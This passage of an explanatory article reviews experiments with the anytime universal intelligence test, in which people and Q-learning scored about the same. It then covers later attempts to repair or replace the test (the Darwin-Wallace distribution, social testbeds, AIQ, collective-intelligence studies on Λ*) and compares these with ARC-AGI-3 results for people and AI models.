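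In 2011 the researchers mainly blamed the universal distribution, which they argued favours very simple patterns and makes rich interaction practically impossible, even in highly complex environments. A companion paper, *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011), adds that a very simple program can beat the smartest human on many simple tasks. A test that gives these tasks most of the weight will therefore overrate simple programs.

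This is a reasonable objection to the theory, but it applies only loosely to Λone. Every test had seven exercises, one of each size, all weighted equally, and the generator again did not favour sequences with a short description. The sequences were short because the researchers chose to make them short.

The exercises were still simple. If their simplicity held people back, people should have done better relative to Q-learning as complexity rose. There is some sign of this, because Q-learning has the stronger negative correlation with complexity and Insa Cabrera's regression line for people is less steep. But the difference is uncertain, and the participants found some of the more complex patterns very difficult. The researchers doubted that people would cope well with harder exercises of this type.

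In 2012 Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also pointed out that Λone does not adapt to the examinee. In the anytime test, an average reward of 0.25 raises the complexity level by an eighth after each environment, so both people and Q-learning would have moved on to harder environments. The fixed test cannot show which of them would have done better in those.

Another reason, according to the 2012 paper, is that the exercises were independent, so people could not reuse what they had learned. This seems to conflict with the 2011 suggestion that people's correlations were weaker because they did carry something over between exercises. Both can be true if people carried over the general rules but not the layouts or sequences, which changed every time. The questionnaire supports this, since most people came to understand the rules during the test but still struggled to memorise the patterns.

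Understanding the test late could have lowered people's scores, because the first three exercises make up three sevenths of the total. But if it did, people should have gained on Q-learning in the later exercises, since Q-learning had to start from scratch each time. The analysis of variance found no significant change in the gap between them. With 20 people, it could have missed a moderate change, and the longer sequences in later exercises may have set people back just as they began to understand the task.

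### Explanations that need another experiment

The researchers acknowledged that tuning Q-learning's settings had given it an advantage over the people, who had no practice. But the tuning runs were 10,000 steps long, so the settings did not exactly fit exercises of 20 to 80 steps.

The discount factor, one of Q-learning's settings, matters even in a short exercise. At the chosen value of 0.35, Q-learning switches to another action after a new one earns nothing. At a value above 0.5, a neutral reward would raise the new action's table entry, and Q-learning would tend to repeat it. An untuned version might well have lost to the people, and the researchers could have checked by running one on the same 140 exercises, without retesting anyone. Even a clear human win would not have fully validated the test if adjusting two numbers was enough to eliminate the human lead.

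The exercises were short, and Q-learning learns slowly. The researchers thought that longer exercises could increase its lead over people, but people might gain more from the extra time. Someone who has memorised the sequence can predict nearly every move, whereas Q-learning cannot tell how far the sequence has got and would go on making mistakes.

Good and Evil also never reacted to the agent, and there were no other agents to compete or cooperate with. This suited Q-learning's table, and it may also have kept the test from measuring a human strength. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite research in which chimpanzees and human children did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causality, while the children did better on social ones. But this does not explain why adults failed to beat Q-learning at a task with no social side.

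The researchers counted the absence of noise as another advantage for Q-learning, whose input contained only the positions of the objects. People also saw the coloured cells, which added some noise. Including the colours in Q-learning's input would have made no difference, because a colour that stays the same throughout an exercise adds no rows to its table. Irrelevant details that changed from step to step would have added many rows, and would probably have hurt Q-learning more than people.

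### A narrow skill, correctly measured

Another reading is that the scores are accurate but measure something other than intelligence. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, argue that the prototype can still be a universal test, but that the results suggest it "does not measure intelligence properly". They call a test universal if any kind of agent can take it, with the same task for everyone and an interface to suit each. Λone may meet that description and still measure only the skill of learning to meet an object that moves in a short loop. Q-learning may really be about as good at this as university staff are.

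The scores fit this reading quite well. People and Q-learning both did much better than chance, and both did worse as the sequences became more complex. They also seem to have scored lower on the same exercises. If the published standard deviations are those of the 20 test averages, the value of F implies a correlation of about 0.45 between each person's score and Q-learning's on the same set.

But the people may have been better at this skill than their scores suggest, since most of them spent about half the test working out what was going on. Working out the rules is arguably part of what an intelligence test should measure. Still, it would have helped to test the same people again on new exercises. If they had then scored much higher than Q-learning, unfamiliarity with the task would explain their first scores, whereas a similar score to Q-learning's would make the narrow-skill reading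 more convincing.

It would also have helped to run the trivial follower, the agent that goes to the cell where Good is now, on these exercises. In the one environment the researchers described in the trial on algorithms, it earned about 0.5, roughly twice what people and Q-learning averaged on Λone. A similar score here would mean that both had done much worse than an agent following a very simple rule, and we could then infer little from their near-tie about how either performs once it has mastered the task.

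## Later studies: attempts to repair or replace the test

After people and Q-learning scored about the same on Λone, its designers first tried to repair the test by adding other agents to the environments. Other researchers built new tests from the same theory. These studies tested only programs, so they cannot show whether a repaired test would measure people and machines on one scale.

### Adding other agents

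A generator that favours short programs will hardly ever produce an environment containing another intelligent agent, because describing such an agent takes a long program. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared this to evaluating intelligence for life on Mars. In 2011 they proposed the Darwin-Wallace distribution, which makes capable agents more common through a simplified form of natural selection. It begins with an environment μ and m agents, π1 to πm, all drawn independently:

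p(μ, π1, …, πm) = 2^(−K(μ)) × 2^(−K(π1)) × … × 2^(−K(πm))

Simple agents therefore predominate at first. The agents then act in the environment, and at each step every agent has a chance d of dying:

d = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

R is the agent's average reward so far, and δ and ε are small numbers. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, an agent that always earns 1 has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and one that always earns −1 has an 11% chance. New agents replace the dead ones, but there is no reproduction or mutation. At each step there is also a small fixed chance that a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay, so an agent gains little by specialising.

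The replacements can come from the original universal distribution or from the current distribution of agents. In the first case, an agent's long-run share is proportional to its starting weight divided by its chance of dying. With the values above, the best possible agent's share grows 11-fold relative to the worst agent's. But if its program is four bits longer, it starts out 16 times rarer, so it remains the rarer of the two. In the second case, the advantage of surviving compounds, and capable agents can come to dominate the population.

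Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can compute this distribution and that it leaves too many choices open for practical use. They suggested approximating it in stages by testing a group of agents together, keeping the best performers, and using them to build the next, harder level. A very capable agent might do badly among simple ones, so they would let rejected agents try again at higher levels.

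### Learners in company

In 2012 Insa-Cabrera and colleagues studied how the presence of other agents affects simple learners. They used 100 environments with nine cells, in which Good and Evil repeated a fixed sequence and left fading rewards behind them. Agents that shared a cell split the reward. They evaluated Q-learning, two of its variants (SARSA and QV-learning), the random agent, the trivial follower and the oracle. They had tuned the three learners in environments without other agents.

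| Agents present | Steps | Average reward of the learners |
|---|---|---|
| One learner alone | 10,000 | approaching 0.5 |
| Three learners and the random agent, competing | 10,000 | below 0.02 |
| Three learners, competing | 100,000 | nearly 0.2 for Q-learning and SARSA, about 0.1 for QV-learning |
| Two Q-learning agents against two SARSA agents | 100,000 | about 0.13 for the better member of each team, near 0 for the other |

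Sharing the rewards explains part of the fall, since the three competing learners together earned about 0.5, roughly what one of them earned alone. But sharing cannot explain the result with the random agent present, because an equal split of 0.5 among four agents would have given each 0.125. When all six agents competed, the follower still collected a good share of the rewards, while the learners did no better than the random agent.

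Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attributed the collapse to the size of the learners' tables. Three learners plus Good and Evil can occupy nine cells in up to 52,488 ways, so even 100,000 steps allow fewer than two visits to each arrangement on average. The same weakness had already lowered Q-learning's score when it shared a space with agents that did not compete with it. This weakness has little to do with social intelligence, because an agent that moves at random has no intentions for a learner to infer.

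When the agents cooperated, each received the average reward of the whole group. This average depended on everyone's moves, so an agent could learn little from it about its own. With the random agent present, the learners did even worse than when they competed. Without it they did slightly better, SARSA most of all. The gap within the teams is harder to interpret, because the researchers sorted each pair into better and worse after seeing the results, so some gap would have appeared even between equally good agents.

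The learners' scores still tended to fall as complexity rose, though the researchers now measured complexity by the compressed length alone, without multiplying it by the length of the movement sequence. But the environments were no longer balanced. The random agent scored below 0 in competition because the other agents took most of the positive rewards, so 0 was no longer the expected score for random behaviour.

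The researchers suggested repeating the human experiment in environments like these, and guessed that people would cope where the learners' performance collapsed, but they did not run the experiment. If people did better, the result would distinguish them from Q-learning, but a learner that could ignore irrelevant objects might do as well as people. *On Measuring Social Intelligence* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo), the published version of the study, leaves out the follower and the oracle, which gave the best evidence that there were still rewards to collect. *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015) later proposed properties for judging whether a set of environments is suitable for measuring social intelligence.

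### Algorithmic IQ

The environments in the 2011 trials followed the universal distribution only loosely. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, followed it much more closely. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, draws random programs and runs each one as an environment. An agent's score is its average result over N programs:

AIQ(π) = (V(π, p1) + … + V(π, pN)) / N

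AIQ draws programs at random, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its chance of being drawn, so AIQ doesn't need the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. It also avoids calculating complexity. For the C-test, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program had meant running more than two trillion programs.

The programs are written in BF, a language with eight instructions. Legg and Veness added a ninth, which writes a random symbol. At each step the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward and an observation. The test discards programs that never read, never write, or take more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. It runs each remaining program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores 0.

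Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 programs. With 100,000 steps per program, the ranking from lowest to highest was as follows:

1. Random.
2. Freq, which usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), the basic form of Q-learning.
4. Q(λ), a more general form of Q-learning.
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
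6. MC-AIXI, a working approximation of AIXI.

This is the order they had expected. In shorter runs, MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its complex model of the environment takes a long time to learn. The order of the others stayed the same. Changing the number of symbols, or the order in which the program writes the reward and the observation, made little difference. These results are some evidence that a reasonable generator produces a reasonable ranking, but the changes were all small variations on one language.

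Legg and Veness also found that MC-AIXI's score rose consistently as it did more planning. This result is more informative because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of which algorithm is cleverer. In the 2011 environments, by contrast, the best settings for Q-learning had involved hardly any planning.

No people took part, and testing them in this form would have been impractical. At 4 seconds per action, the 100,000 steps for a single program would take a person more than four and a half days without a break. Commenting on the human result from Λone, Legg and Veness suspected that its environments had a simple random pattern structure, which suits algorithms better than people.

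### Groups of agents on Λ*

At Monash University, Chmait, Dowe and colleagues used the test to compare groups of agents with individuals. They began with a technical report, *Measuring Universal Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems Using the Anytime Intelligence Test*. Their 2016 paper, *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, used a version called Λ* (Lambda star), set on a grid whose opposite edges join up. An agent earns 1 for sharing a cell with Good and 0.5 for being next to it, and loses the same amounts near Evil. Each agent or group went through 1,000 exercises of 50 steps.

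The scores below are averages per agent in groups of ten. The numbers of cells follow from the researchers' measure of uncertainty, which is the logarithm of the number of ways to place Good and Evil.

| Agent or group | About 100 cells | About 900 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Q-learning, alone | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Q-learning group with a shared table | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Local search, alone | 0.34 | 0.04 |
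| Local search group that pools what its members see | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Local search group that imitates an oracle | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Oracle | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Local search always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest reward. It beat Q-learning at every grid size, although Q-learning had 100 practice rounds before each exercise. The comparison is not quite even, because local search uses the rewards visible in neighbouring cells, whereas Q-learning's table distinguished situations only by the agent's position and the step number. Including the step number gave Q-learning the information about timing that it had lacked in 2011, but enlarged the table to 5,000 situations on the small grid and 45,000 on the large one.

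Chmait and colleagues concluded that groups can do better than isolated agents. For Q-learning, the advantage may come largely from practice, because ten agents that update one shared table gain experience ten times as fast. Pooling observations is a clearer case of cooperation. It helped little on the small grid but raised the score fivefold on the large one, where a single agent rarely sees Good.

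The researchers also started every agent next to Good, to separate the difficulty of finding Good from that of following it. Scores still fell as the movement patterns became more complex, even for local search, which does not learn. Difficulty in learning the pattern therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

Chmait and colleagues treated Λ* as a test of certain abilities in search, prediction and compression, and used "intelligence" to mean success on it. They did not assume that it measures general intelligence. In the thesis *Understanding Collective Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems* (2017), Chmait goes further, calling test scores an unreliable guide to how an agent will perform on tasks of different difficulty, and offers a mathematical model to predict that performance instead.

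None of these studies ran the full anytime algorithm on both people and machines. The anYnt project, which ended in December 2011, lists no paper describing such a trial. In 2013 the test's designers, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, described its result as how far an agent can get in complexity and speed, no longer as the agent's mean reward.

### From one score to several abilities

In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to give their programs IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that a test made of problems selected because people solve them and programs fail them would work like a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs. It would distinguish people from current machines without measuring intelligence, and it would need replacing whenever the machines improved. The same objection applies to a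 test that uses environments with several agents on the grounds that Q-learning's performance collapses in them.

They also argued that the methods psychologists use to validate a test don't carry over to machines. Psychologists judge how hard a problem is by how many people fail it, and judge what it measures by how scores on it correlate with scores on other problems. Both methods need a population, and there is no standard population of machines. A programmer can write a program that solves the hard problems and fails the easy ones. Correlations found in people don't hold for machines either. Simple programs had succeeded at completing series, which correlates with general intelligence in people, while reading distorted letters, which probably has little to do with it, defeated the programs of the time. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the difficulty of a problem should be derived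 from theory, as it is in the C-test.

By 2017 the aim had shifted from a single score to separate scores for several cognitive abilities. In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reviewed about thirty programs that took intelligence tests and found that very few could handle more than one kind of test. They called for separate scores so that researchers could compare machines with humans and other animals. To discourage specialised programs, they recommended replacing fixed collections of problems with generators that produce many kinds of new ones.

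A profile could show that Q-learning matches people at following an object in a short loop without implying that the two are equally intelligent. But someone has to choose which abilities to include and which tasks measure them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted to base these choices on theory too, because the statistical method psychologists use to group human abilities depends on a population.

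### People and current models in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives people and AI models the same unfamiliar interactive games and compares how many actions they need. At first it separated people from models far more sharply than Λone had. Against a human baseline of 100%, ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models* gives GPT-5.5 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%. By November 2026 the strongest models had closed the gap. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives GPT-6.2 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Several other models from that autumn remain below 6%. The score also depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests.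 The model needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

The choice of games and baseline favoured people. ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of ten people had solved completely, according to a passage that the forum user brianpeiris quotes. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, explains that the original baseline was the second-best human result, so 100% was not an average person's score. In *momom2's shortform*, momom2, a critic of the benchmark, roughly estimates the human average at 40% to 80%. Even 40% is far above what the models scored in the spring, so the test did separate people from models then. ARC-AGI-3 still separates people from many weaker models, but no longer from the best. This doesn't count against it the way the tie with Q-learning counted against Λone, because GPT-6.2 may really be as good as people at learning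 such games.
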